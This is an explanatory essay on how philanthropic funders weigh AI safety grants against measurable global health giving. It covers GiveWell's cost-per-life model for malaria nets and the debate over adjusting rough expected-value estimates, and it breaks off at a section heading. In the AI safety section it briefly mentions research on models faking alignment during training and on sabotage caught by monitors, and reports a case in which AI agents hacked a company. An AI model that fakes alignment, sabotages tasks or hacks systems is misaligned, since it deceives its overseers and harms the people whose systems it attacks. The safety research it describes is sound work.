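# How funders have weighed speculative AI work against measurable global health giving

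## The two kinds of giving and how each is measured

Coefficient Giving, an American philanthropic funder, has committed $4.5 billion for 2026 to 2028, mainly to health programmes in poor countries, including at least $2 billion for malaria (Reid 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*). It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026 alone to making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe (Coefficient Giving, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*).

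Health charities can measure much of their work by counting nets delivered, children vaccinated, and deaths per thousand births before and after. People who work on AI safety hope to prevent disasters that have never happened and whose likelihood experts dispute. If the danger is real, the benefit could be far larger than that of any health programme. Since about 2010, a small group of donors and researchers, many connected with effective altruism (a movement that looks for the ways of giving that help others most), has tried to decide how much money each kind of work should get.

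GiveWell, Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving recur in that history. GiveWell, which Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in 2007, researches which programmes save or improve the most lives per dollar and publishes its reasoning. GiveWell (2026) reported directing $427 million in its 2025 reporting year, which it expects to save 86,000 lives. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In 2011 GiveWell began looking for giving opportunities beyond charities with strong trial evidence, and Good Ventures joined the search. Their joint project took the name Open Philanthropy in 2014, separated from GiveWell in 2017 and became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Good Ventures is still its largest funder.

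### From a mosquito net to a cost per life saved

In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for insecticide-treated mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Against Malaria Foundation will buy the nets and help distribute them between 2027 and 2029. Coefficient Giving (2026) is paying $212 million of the total.

The estimate behind the grant starts with trials in several countries that compared people who received nets with people who did not. A 2018 systematic review pooled the results. From that review, GiveWell calculated that a year of effective protection cuts a child's risk of dying from malaria by 24% to 56%, depending on the place (*The Research behind Our $276 Million Grant for Malaria Nets in DRC*).

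To convert a percentage into lives saved, GiveWell needs to know how many children would die without nets, and the data on this are poor. Its three sources for the share of Congolese children who die before five range from 6.8% to 9.3%, and GiveWell weighted them equally to get 8.4%. In the notes to *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), GiveWell attributes 56% of those deaths to malaria. Malaria directly causes 35.5%, and GiveWell adds 0.569 indirect deaths for each direct one, since malaria can weaken a child who then dies of something else. GiveWell thinks the 56% could plausibly be off by 30% in either direction. It estimates that malaria kills 0.88% of unprotected children under five each year in the areas the grant covers.

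GiveWell then adjusts for conditions outside a trial. About 8% of nets go missing before delivery. Nets also wear out. In survey data, more than 80% of children under one slept under a net soon after a campaign, about half did two years later, and about 20% did after three years. Some children would have had nets anyway. The largest adjustment is for what other funders would have done. The grant pays for 92 million nets, but GiveWell counts only 46 million as additional, mostly because the Global Fund, the main international funder of malaria programmes, would otherwise have bought some nets and will now spend that money on delivering them. The cost is therefore about $6 per additional net.

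The result is 67,000 deaths averted, or about $4,100 of the grant per life saved. Each death averted takes nearly 700 additional nets, because most of the children who sleep under the nets would have survived without them. GiveWell estimates that earlier grants to the same charity, from 2022 to 2024, averaged $5,500 per life saved, and its *Our Top Charities* (2025) gives averages between $3,500 and $5,500 for its four recommended programmes.

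The figure of 67,000 people saved by the nets is a calculation, since no one can identify which people they saved, but unlike a guess, it has parts that researchers can check. GiveWell did this with a 2023–24 household survey, comparing children born in the year after a net campaign with those born just before it. Mortality was 1.3 percentage points, or 16%, lower in the later group, while the model implied a fall of at most about 14%. GiveWell's *Footnotes for “Our Largest Grant To Date”* gives a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 2.8 points to a rise of 0.3, so this comparison alone does not rule out no effect, although a joint test across all the groups born after campaigns gave stronger evidence. In its announcement, GiveWell stated the result more firmly, saying it had confirmed that nets significantly reduce child deaths in DRC.

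Checks can also find weaker results than the model assumes. For seasonal malaria chemoprevention, a programme of monthly preventive medicine, GiveWell assumes from trials that treatment cuts malaria by 79%. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) acknowledges that one large study of the programme in ordinary use found reductions of only 25% to 55%. GiveWell kept the trial figure, counted the study against the programme, and said it did not know why the results differed.

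### Multiples of a benchmark, in two different units

Cost per life saved cannot be used to compare malaria nets with a programme that raises incomes, so GiveWell uses moral weights, which assign a number of units to each kind of good outcome. The weights are value judgements that no trial could supply. Doubling one person's consumption for a year is worth 1 unit. In the 2024 version, averting the death of a child under five from malaria was worth 116 units, and averting the death of someone older was worth 73.

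GiveWell then compares each programme with a benchmark, the good that a dollar does as cash for someone living on $2.15 a day. GiveWell (2026) puts this at about 0.003 units per dollar, so that one unit costs roughly $300. When GiveWell rates the DRC nets at "16x", it means that a dollar spent on them does about 16 times as much good as the benchmark. The steps are easiest to follow in the breakdown that GiveWell published in 2024 for preventive malaria medicine in Bauchi, a state in Nigeria:

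| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Donation | $1,000,000 |
| Cost to treat one child for a season | $5.04 |
| Children treated | about 198,000 |
| Yearly risk of death from malaria without treatment | 0.43% |
| Share of those deaths that fall in the treatment season | 70% |
| Reduction in deaths from treatment | 79% |
| Deaths averted among under-fives | 469 |
| Cost per death averted | about $2,100 |
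| Multiple of the benchmark, from those deaths alone | 16x |
| Multiple after all other benefits and adjustments | 21x |

The last step adds deaths averted among older people and the higher incomes that healthier children may earn as adults. It also raises the total by 34% for smaller effects and lowers it by 16% because the donation may lead other funders to spend their money elsewhere.

Until November 2025, GiveWell called these figures multiples of "cash", meaning cash transfers from the charity GiveDirectly. GiveWell then concluded from new research that GiveDirectly's programme does three to four times as much good as previously estimated. It kept the old value as its benchmark but stopped tying it to GiveDirectly. A 16x programme is therefore only four or five times as good as a GiveDirectly transfer, which is easy to miss when reading older comparisons.

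Coefficient Giving also uses "x", but its 1x is the value of giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000 a year. At 1,000x, according to its *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), each dollar does as much good as giving that person $1,000, or buys years of healthy life at $100 each. An extra dollar matters much more to someone on $2.15 a day than to someone on $50,000 a year, so the same programme gets a far higher number on Coefficient Giving's scale than on GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) converts 9x in GiveWell's units to roughly 2,000x in Coefficient Giving's, a ratio of about 220 to one.

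That rate is an estimate, because the two organisations would score the same grant differently even in the same units. Coefficient Giving gives health 25% more weight relative to income than GiveWell does. GiveWell marks down uncertain evidence more heavily but counts more side benefits. In 2025 the two compared their estimates for a sample of each other's grants. Coefficient Giving's estimates for GiveWell's grants were on average 1.11 times GiveWell's. For its own grants, many of which pay for policy campaigns or scientific research, its estimates were roughly three times GiveWell's. Coefficient Giving settled on an adjustment of 1.6, which it calls a "fudge factor".

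The two teams share a history and use similar methods, yet their estimates differed by a factor of three when a grant's value depended on guesses about whether a policy would pass or how long its effects would last. Estimating the value of AI safety grants requires such guesses at almost every step.

### What an AI safety grant buys

AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI through research, policy work and the training of people. The money mostly pays for staff and computing time. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, or getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Redwood Research is to receive more than $70 million over two years. It studies how to keep AI systems from doing damage even if they try to, and how a model might pretend during training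 to have accepted its trainers' aims. Epoch AI, which tests what AI systems can do and tracks how fast they improve, has a $68 million grant over three years. Coefficient Giving also encourages its grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries, and has hired a head of AI policy work in Washington.

Much of this work produces results that someone can check. Researchers can instruct a model to sabotage a task, for instance, and count how often a monitoring system catches it. But they cannot convert that count into a number of lives saved, because they lack the kinds of evidence GiveWell could use for bed nets. Malaria kills children every year, so GiveWell could start from a death rate, then use trials comparing villages with and without nets, and look at a survey afterwards. Nobody has a rate for AI catastrophes, and there is no second world without the grants to compare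 with ours. Observing the outcome afterwards would also reveal little. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe this century is 5%, and a decade of grants lowers it to 4%. That would be an enormous achievement, but the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would rise only from 95% to 96%, and someone who lived through the century would have almost no way of telling whether the grants had done anything.

Smaller incidents give partial evidence. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped investigate a case in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face over several days. Such a case shows that a kind of failure can happen, but not how likely such failures are to grow into a catastrophe or what share of that risk a particular grant removes.

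The funders report the two kinds of giving differently. GiveWell's yearly summary leads with money and lives saved. Coefficient Giving's update on AI gives the sums it has committed, which it treats as a proxy for how many promising opportunities it is finding. When explaining its support for GiveWell, Coefficient Giving also wrote that evidence that would change its decisions is harder to get in some of its other areas, though it did not name AI.

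AI capabilities work is separate from safety work. It makes AI systems more powerful or applies them to tasks such as diagnosing disease or designing drugs. Its benefits can often be measured by ordinary means, such as testing a diagnostic tool in a trial. A donor who funds such a tool is making a health grant and need not believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. The two kinds of work can overlap, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. Some grants fit neither category. In 2026 Coefficient Giving offered $10–30 million for work on how AI will affect health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. The money is for research and policy that prepare for AI's effects. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) states that the call is not for building new AI tools.

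### Expected value and the last dollar

Donors who want to compare bed nets with AI safety usually turn to expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. At $4,100 per life, a donor who spends $1 million on nets saves about 240 people. Suppose the same money, spent on AI safety research, has one chance in 100,000 of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people, and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 100 million divided by 100,000, or 1,000 lives, about four times as many as the nets would save. If the chance is one in a million, the expected value falls to 100 lives, fewer than the nets would save. The two options are equal at a chance of about one in 410,000.

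The AI figures in this example are invented, and no experiment could distinguish one chance in 100,000 from one in a million. The expected value of the nets is also uncertain. GiveWell's estimate for the DRC grant runs from 5.4 times the benchmark at the 25th percentile to 20.8 times at the 75th. But that is a factor of about four, and surveys can reduce the uncertainty in the inputs. In 2011 GiveWell argued that the rougher an estimate is, the less a donor should move away from their prior, the view they held before seeing it.

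Expected values also help a funder decide when to stop making grants. A funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness a funder will accept, and it depends on how much money is available as well as how good the programmes are. GiveWell sets its bar at the level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it. In 2026, with more money coming in, it lowered the bar from 8x to 6x, which it expected to allow about $90 million in grants that it might not otherwise have made, according to GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). The low end of the DRC range, 5.4x, is below even the new bar, so GiveWell's own estimates imply a little more than a one-in-four chance that its largest grant falls below it.

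A funder deciding where to spend more money should compare programmes by their marginal value, the good that the next dollar would do, rather than their average value. The DRC grant averages 16x, but GiveWell made it larger by including provinces where it expected nets to do less good per dollar, closer to the bar. If a funder's last $1 million for nets achieves 6x and its last $1 million for vaccines achieves 9x, moving $1 million from nets to vaccines does 50% more good with that money. As more money moves, the remaining vaccine projects do less good per dollar and the nets losing funding are ones that do more, so the gap narrows. The funder should stop moving money when the last dollar does equal good in both programmes.

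Coefficient Giving says the most important reason for the size of its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommendations was that moving money towards GiveWell would do more good. It had lowered its own bar for health and wellbeing grants to about 1,000x, or 4.5x in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell's bar was 6x. This reasoning requires a unit that both sides accept, and even within global health the two organisations differ in how much they trust the comparison. Coefficient Giving uses the numbers to guide how it allocates large sums, though it does not take them literally. GiveWell gives them less weight, arguing that "estimates for speculative work are highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions".

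## GiveWell's 2011 case against taking estimates literally

The hypothetical AI grant beat the bed nets if its chance of success was one in 100,000 but not if it was one in a million, and nobody could say which was right. Some donors did not see this as much of an obstacle. They reasoned that if a guess is as likely to be too low as too high, a donor can treat it as the expected value and fund the option with the highest one. Holden Karnofsky argued against this in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), and people in effective altruism were still responding to the post eight years later.

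### Ranking charities by a formula

The donors Karnofsky had in mind wrote down a formula for the good a programme does per dollar, guessed any values they didn't know, and ranked programmes by the results without considering how reliable each result was.

In 2010, for example, Will Crouch of Giving What We Can, a group that encourages people to give to effective charities, defended a charity called Deworm the World. *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on health in poor countries, put the cost of treating intestinal worms at $3.40 per year of healthy life. About 74% of the charity's spending went on treatment programmes in Kenya and India. Crouch assumed that the charity wasted the rest, which raised the cost to $4.60. That was still slightly better than the best figure for tuberculosis treatment and far better than the figures for bed nets, so Crouch saw no need to look into the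 charity's other work before recommending it. Assuming 26% waste did not address the larger doubt, which was whether the $3.40 estimate was itself badly wrong.

Other people told GiveWell that charities working to prevent human extinction must be the best to support, since any imaginable chance of success would outweigh everything else.

Karnofsky thought that taking estimates literally conflicted with common sense. Suppose someone can save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit, but guesses wildly that giving the $1,000 to medical research would save two lives. Taken literally, that estimate makes the research the better choice, even though it is a wild guess. Donors who decide this way also have little reason to pay for checking estimates. If people believed they could control the weather, and the estimated value of doing so was far above that of anything else, then spending money to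 find out whether they could would seem to take money from the best cause. Charities would adapt to such donors. A charity could announce that it worked on the programme with the highest estimate, then publish as little as possible about its results, since the details might show it was achieving less.

Toby Ord, a philosopher and a founder of Giving What We Can, agreed in the comments that raw figures need adjusting, but thought the post conflated whether donors should maximise expected value with how they should calculate it. Karnofsky accepted that only the method of calculation was in dispute.

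### Three reviews against two hundred

The simplest example in the post compares two restaurants on the website Yelp, one averaging five stars from three reviews and the other averaging 4.75 from 200. Most people would expect a better meal at the second, despite its lower average.

BeerAdvocate, a site where drinkers rate beers, handled such cases by giving each beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was 3.66 at the time, and averaging these with the real reviews. Under this formula, the first restaurant would score (3 × 5 + 10 × 3.66) / 13, or 3.97, and the second would score 4.70.

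The imaginary reviews act as a prior, and BeerAdvocate gave no reason for using ten of them instead of one or 100. The choice doesn't change the order of these two restaurants, which score 4.67 and 4.74 with one imaginary review and 3.70 and 4.39 with 100. But Karnofsky recalled that when BeerAdvocate reduced the number of imaginary reviews, little-known beers overtook the famous ones at the top of its list.

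BeerAdvocate's method is harder to apply to charities. The site can calculate the average score of its beers, but nobody knows how much good the average charity does per dollar, or even whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. Cost-effectiveness estimates also have no equivalent of the number of reviews, which shows how much to trust a beer's score. Karnofsky proposed using the likely size of the estimate's error instead, and asked Dario Amodei, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic ten years later and became its chief executive, to write up the mathematics.

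The model starts with the donor's prior for the charity's true value, T, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation p. The standard deviation measures spread: about two-thirds of a bell curve lies within one standard deviation of its mean. The estimate, E, equals the true value plus an error, and the error follows its own bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation s. Bayes' rule tells the donor to take how plausible each value of T was beforehand and multiply it by how likely that value was to produce the estimate. The product is proportional to

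exp(−(T − m)² / 2p²) × exp(−(E − T)² / 2s²)

This is another bell curve. Its mean is at its peak, where the two squared terms add up to the smallest total. Setting the derivative to zero gives (T − m)/p² = (E − T)/s², and solving for T gives

adjusted mean = (m/p² + E/s²) / (1/p² + 1/s²)

The adjusted mean is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by one divided by its variance (the standard deviation squared). The adjusted curve has a variance of 1 / (1/p² + 1/s²), where p and s are the standard deviations of the prior and the estimate. This is always smaller than the variance of either one.

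In GiveWell's charts, the prior has a mean of 0, which represents an ordinary use of the money, and a standard deviation of 1. The estimate is always 10, far better than the donor thought possible, and is as likely to be too high as too low. Only the size of its error changes. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, the estimate and the prior have equal weight, and the adjusted mean is 5. If the standard deviation is 2, the estimate has a weight of 1/4 against the prior's 1, and the adjusted mean is 2. If it is 10, the estimate's weight is 1/100, and the adjusted mean is about 0.1.

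In the first of those cases, the prior makes a value near 10 almost impossible and the estimate makes a value near 0 almost impossible, yet combining them gives an answer halfway between. In a comment on the copy of the post on the forum LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had long argued that advanced AI was dangerous, wrote that such a prior and estimate cannot both be right. A donor who met this case in real life would need to find out which of the two was wrong.

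### When a bigger claim counts for less

So far the error has been a number chosen separately from the estimate. Karnofsky next supposed that it grows with the claim. Someone says an action is worth X, but the figure is so rough that the right answer could easily be 0 or 2X. Karnofsky expressed this as an error with a standard deviation of X. With the same prior as before, the estimate's weight is now 1/X², and

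adjusted value = (X/X²) / (1 + 1/X²) = X / (X² + 1)

The good a donor should expect from an action is highest at X = 1, where it is 0.5. It falls to 0.4 at X = 2, about 0.1 at X = 10, and about 0.001 at X = 1,000. Above X = 1, a donor should therefore expect less from an action as the good claimed for it increases.

Karnofsky used this result against Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic to harm X people, where X is enormous, if he does not get it. Someone who takes expected values literally might put the chance that the threat is empty at 99.99%. Paying then has an expected value of 0.0001X, which justifies paying if X is large enough. Under Karnofsky's formula the adjusted value is less than 1/X, so a larger threat is a weaker reason to pay. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) later examined how far allowing for one's own mistakes about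 expected value protects against such demands.

The right discount for an optimistic estimate depends on how unreliable the estimate is and how far it lies from the prior. Donors who sense that a figure is too optimistic often multiply it by 10% or 1% and feel they have been careful, but for a very large and very rough claim, the right discount may be thousands of times bigger.

### What happens when the assumptions change

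Larger claims count for less only because the model assumes that the error grows with the claim. If the error stayed at s regardless of the claim X, the adjusted value would be X/(1 + s²), which rises in proportion to X, so a large enough claim could always persuade a donor with a fixed level of doubt.

Karnofsky developed the model further that November, in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*. In the comments, Ord asked why the error should grow so fast and suggested using half of X or the square root of X instead. Using half of X makes little difference, moving the peak to a value of 1 at X = 2. Using the square root changes the shape of the curve, because the adjusted value becomes X/(X + 1), which keeps rising towards 1 as X grows.

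| Estimate (X) | Adjusted value, error fixed at 10 | Adjusted value, error = square root of X | Adjusted value, error = X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,901 | 1.0 | 0.000001 |

Karnofsky chose the last column, where the error equals the estimate, because it holds the chance that the true value is zero or worse constant at 16%. This seems fair for back-of-the-envelope figures, which usually come from multiplying several guesses. Someone whose figure rises from 5 to 500 because one guess went up knows no more than before. But Ron Noble pointed out that the assumption has a strange implication, which is that the better a charity looks, the more seriously the donor has to take the possibility that it is among the worst in the world. For example, an estimate of 1,000 with an error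 of 1,000 leaves a 2% chance, before accounting for the prior, that the true value is below −1,000.

A bell curve is also a poor description of how much charities differ. Carl Shulman, who studied the risk of human extinction, noted that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving programmes in rich ones. On a bell curve, only one charity in tens of thousands would be four standard deviations above the average, and only one in hundreds of billions would be seven above it. Someone who believed in such a curve could not accept, even in hindsight, that smallpox vaccination had done much more good than usual. Karnofsky agreed that nobody should hold the prior literally. He used a bell curve to keep the illustration simple, and the analysis would carry over to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of a charity's value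 follows a bell curve instead of the value itself.

GiveWell's argument does carry over to speculative AI work, but the result depends on the spread of the donor's prior, which nobody knows. In an invented example, one estimate puts bed nets at 10x cash, with an error of 0.3 powers of ten, so the true figure is probably between 5x and 20x. Another puts an AI safety grant at 1,000,000x, with an error of 3 powers of ten, so the true figure is probably between 1,000x and a billion. The donor's prior is centred on 1x. If its spread (the standard deviation, in powers of ten) is 0.5, about 95% of charities fall between 0.1x and 10x. If the spread is 1, they fall between 0.01x and 100x.

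The earlier formula now applies to the powers of ten. With the wider prior, the prior's weight is 1 and the AI estimate's is 1/9, so the adjusted centre is 6 × (1/9) / (10/9) = 0.6 powers of ten, or about 4x. This is the median, so the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. The expected value, or mean, is higher because very large multiples pull it up. For example, an even chance of 0.1x or 10x is centred on 1x but has a mean of about 5x. For a log-normal distribution, the mean is 10 raised to the power of the centre plus 1.15 times the variance. The variance here is 0.9, so the mean is 10 to the power of about 1.64, or 43x.

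| | Bed nets | AI safety grant |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 10x | 1,000,000x |
| Error, in powers of ten | 0.3 | 3 |
| Adjusted mean, prior spread 0.5 | 6.5x | 2.8x |
| Adjusted mean, prior spread 1 | 10x | 43x |
| Adjusted median, prior spread 0.5 | 5.4x | 1.5x |
| Adjusted median, prior spread 1 | 8.3x | 4.0x |

Nets have the higher expected value under the narrower prior, and AI work has the higher expected value under the wider one. The two are equal, at about 9x each, when the prior's spread is 0.74. GiveWell's findings are not enough to determine which prior is right. A 16x programme, such as the nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, would be in the top 1% of charities under the narrower prior and the top 11% under the wider one, but an organisation that has searched for years might well find a few in the top 1%.

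One reason to distrust the wider prior, however, is that it gives a mean of about 14x to a charity the donor knows nothing about. This is more than the 10x for nets, so a donor who believed it should prefer a charity picked at random to one whose programme is supported by several trials. Greater doubt about the AI estimate would not put nets ahead, because as the estimate's error grows, its adjusted mean falls towards 14x but never below it. The prior mean, which is set before anyone estimates anything, is also about a third of AI's 43x. Roughly 60% of that prior mean comes from the 2% or so of charities that do more than 100x.

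This does not make the narrower prior correct, and the choice of prior also affects comparisons within global health. David Barry, commenting on GiveWell's August post, assumed that a published cost of $100 per life saved for treating schistosomiasis, a disease caused by worms, was a top-5% figure. If the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by up to a factor of 10, a typical charity would spend $260 to save a life. With a factor of 10,000, it would spend $4,500. Barry suspected that Giving What We Can and GiveWell disagreed about this spread.

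### Are large effects rare enough?

The longest reply was a March 2013 LessWrong post, *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. Existential risks are those that threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's future. The post accepts that rough estimates need adjusting, but argues that a reasonable adjustment would not turn the best charities working on these risks from good choices into bad ones.

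Its opening example, which doesn't use bell curves, is a charity that wants to invent a device. The device has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise about equally likely to be worth 0 or 1. The possibility that it is worth 1 contributes about 0.5 to the expected value, and the possibility that it is worth 100 contributes 0.01. Then an analyst, who is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three values at random, reports that the device is worth 100. This report is four times as likely if the device is worth 100 as it is if the device is worth 0 or 1, so the ratio of the two contributions changes from 50:1 to 50:4. The possibility that the device is worth 1 still contributes more, as Karnofsky would expect.

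But if the extreme outcome is worth 100,000 at the same odds, it contributes 10, twenty times as much as the modest outcome, even before the analyst's estimate is considered. The result depends on whether the probability of an effect falls faster than its size grows. Karnofsky had named the same condition in GiveWell's November post. He thought that if the probability of doing at least X falls more slowly than X rises, the prior itself has strange and troubling implications.

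According to the LessWrong reply, charities that reduce existential risk can still be the better choice when a prior meets the condition. Suppose the number of lives that $1 million saves follows a power law, which has a much fatter tail than a bell curve, and that one charity in 1,000 saves at least 1,000 lives and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The second result is 100 times as large but 1,000 times as rare, so the evidence for it has to be about ten times as strong to make up the difference. Evidence that strong is hard to get but possible. With a bell curve, the density ten standard deviations from the centre is about 10²² times lower than at the centre, and no evidence about a charity could overcome that.

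The reply also compares AI research with foreign aid, which it assumes saves one life per $1,000. Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had estimated that research on AI risk saved eight existing lives per dollar. Even if future generations counted for nothing, AI research would be worse than aid only if the chance that Salamon's estimate was right were less than about one in 10,000. Tracking asteroids, a danger scientists understand much better, was estimated to cost $10,000 per existing life saved, which is worse than aid unless the donor also values the future that an impact would destroy.

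The AI comparison is weaker than it looks. It treats the estimate as either correct or worth nothing, although a product of guesses can be wrong by any amount. A higher guess also makes the test easier to pass. If Salamon had estimated 8,000 lives per dollar, the research would have passed even with a one-in-ten-million chance that the estimate was correct. Karnofsky objected in 2011 to exactly this step of picking a probability that sounds humble and applying it to a claim of any size.

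Another point in the reply, about double counting, is hard to dispute. Whoever made an estimate may already have lowered it because it seemed too good to be true, so a donor who adjusts it again may count the same doubt twice.

Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, answered that the prior described how good an action would look to someone better informed, who had corrected the donor's model and filled in its missing parts, and that critics had misread it as describing how much good might actually happen. Out of 100 investments by a naive investor, a few may make enormous gains, yet an adviser would still expect each one to lose money. Similarly, the future may hold great successes although no donor today can identify a donation with an extraordinary expected value. This answers much of Shulman's criticism but seems less convincing for asteroids. The danger they pose and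 the cost and effect of tracking them are all fairly well known, so if the long future counts, a donation to tracking would itself have an enormous expected value.

Karnofsky also replaced the single prior with several models of the same decision, giving each model less weight the more it might change with improvement. A coin toss that pays $100 for heads and a poorly understood business with a guessed 50% chance of paying $100 both have an expected value of $50. Someone whose past investments have mostly failed should still choose the coin toss. That record is a second model, and it should lower the estimate for the business more than the estimate for the coin toss, because the business's odds are a guess.

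Karnofsky said this result did not depend on thin tails. But according to a note added in July 2014, the calculations used medians because very fat tails produced unrealistically high means. Karnofsky believed the general points also held for means, but had not constructed an example to show it. In the invented comparison above, nets beat AI under both priors when judged by medians, but under only one when judged by means. A donor who wants to do the most good in expectation needs the mean, so the 2014 version does not make the choice of prior any less important for that donor.

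### Picking the highest of many guesses

Adjusting estimates also helps with a problem that arises when a donor compares many options. James Smith and Robert Winkler, who study decision-making, described it in 2006 and called it the optimizer's curse. In their illustration, which the Effective Altruism Forum quotes under *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all truly worth zero, and each estimate is unbiased, with an error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimate will still expect 0.85 on average and get zero, because choosing this way favours estimates that happen to be too high.

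The effect grows with the number of options and the size of the errors. If ten causes are all truly worth 1x and the errors are 0.3 powers of ten, as for the nets in the invented example, the highest estimate will typically be about 3x. With errors of 3 powers of ten, as for the AI grant, it will typically be in the tens of thousands. So if a donor surveys several speculative causes and one appears to be 30,000 times as good as cash, that is roughly the result error alone would produce.

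Luke Muehlhauser, who soon afterwards led the Singularity Institute, connected this research with GiveWell in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* in September 2011. He imagined Karnofsky receiving a complex analysis in favour of an intervention against existential risk and wondering whether to be sceptical. Like Smith and Winkler, he recommended stating a prior, adjusting every estimate, and only then ranking the options. The roughest estimates move furthest towards the prior, which removes the advantage that error would otherwise give them in the ranking.

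In 2019 Christian Smith, who had been in charge of GiveWell's main cost-effectiveness analyses for most of his two and a half years there, argued in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* that this correction often fails. Smith accepted the mathematics. An organisation with a long record of both its estimates and the measured results could use that record to work out a prior. Donors comparing speculative causes have no such record, because many of the causes are new and nobody has measured the results of most philanthropic programmes.

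Christian Smith wrote that donors have only hazy probabilities. Asked how likely it is that someone will build a working computer copy of a human brain within a lifetime, a person might think of one in 10,000, then one in 100, and settle on one in 1,000. Nothing supports that figure over the other two, but in a formula it looks about as reliable as the chance of a coin landing heads. A prior over how much good charities do is at least as hazy, and putting it into Bayes' rule can make a donor more confident in the answer without making the answer any better. In the invented example, changing the prior's spread from 0.5 to 1 reversed the ranking, and few people could say from experience which spread was closer to the truth.

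Karnofsky had not proposed calculating the adjustment either. He wrote in the 2011 post that reasonable formal adjustments are rarely possible, and that a prior built only from what one can name and justify may be worse than a gut feeling. Christian Smith found this puzzling. He argued that anyone who can draw a curve for their prior can put it through the formula, so an intuition that nobody can draw is probably not a prior, and that Karnofsky was recommending something closer to ordinary critical thinking.

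Karnofsky's method may not really be "Bayesian", but the case against using raw estimates depends only on the premise that rougher estimates deserve less weight, which Christian Smith also accepts.

In the comments on GiveWell's August post, Amodei wrote that the mathematics was meant to show that an unadjusted estimate misleads, and that using it for precise calculations would be much harder. Amodei thought that expected value was a sound goal but often a poor working method, just as nobody would explain the Second World War by simulating every particle on Earth. Amodei also doubted ever really having to choose between a charity reducing existential risk and one relieving poverty. In Amodei's view, most of the extreme technologies that people worried about were poorly understood and fairly distant, and it was unclear what a private donor could do about them. The existential risks that Amodei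 took seriously at the time were mainly asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

### Checking a charity from several sides

GiveWell responded by collecting more kinds of evidence instead of refining the formula. Its November post shows why this should work. Suppose a donor has K independent estimates of the same charity, all equal to X and each with a standard error of X. Their combined variance is X²/K, and the adjusted value becomes KX/(X² + K). The highest possible adjusted value is 0.5 with one estimate, 1 with four, and 5 with 100, where the peak is at X = 10. Beyond the peak, a larger X still lowers the adjusted value, but with more estimates the peak is higher and occurs at a larger X. A donor with few independent estimates gains more from finding another one than from finding a charity with a higher estimate.

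The estimates have to be independent, and Karnofsky doubted that formal cost-effectiveness estimates ever are, since they tend to share data, assumptions and simplifications. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of estimates is worth no more than two independent ones. Ten spreadsheets that start from the same guess about the chance of an AI catastrophe would be little more informative than one.

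GiveWell therefore looked for ways a charity's account of its work could be false, and checked them. Karnofsky's comparison of bed nets with deworming is an example. Several randomised trials and several national campaigns had found similar benefits from nets, and the benefits showed up as fewer deaths, which people tend to record. For deworming, everyone agreed that the pills reduced infections for a while, but the evidence that children were better off as a result was much thinner. Karnofsky knew of only one randomised trial that also tried to count the benefits to untreated children, and it covered 75 schools in one part of Kenya. A formula could in principle have included all this as a larger error for deworming, but Karnofsky could not see how to put a number on it.

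GiveWell also required a charity's estimated cost-effectiveness to be reasonably high. Above that threshold, it paid little attention to differences in the estimates and preferred the charity with the stronger evidence. Under this rule, an AI charity that claimed a million times the benefit of bed nets would still have to give donors evidence they could check.

The evidence for a charity did not have to come from a trial. Karnofsky wrote in 2014 that a donor who knew the people and issues in a field well enough could be justified in supporting a charity with a very small estimated chance of success. He also believed in taking precautions against the most threatening risks one can think of, and saw this as a reason to work on global catastrophes even when nobody could calculate the expected value precisely.

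## GiveWell and the Singularity Institute, 2010 to 2012

While Karnofsky was developing these arguments, GiveWell's readers kept asking about a charity to which the arguments clearly applied, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute wanted the first machine far more intelligent than people to be a "Friendly AI", meaning one with goals that people would welcome. It spent about $500,000 a year and had no results of the kind GiveWell usually measured. Karnofsky gave his opinion of it three times between 2010 and 2012 and never recommended it, although he agreed with much of what it said about the danger from AI.

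### A serious risk and a doubtful charity

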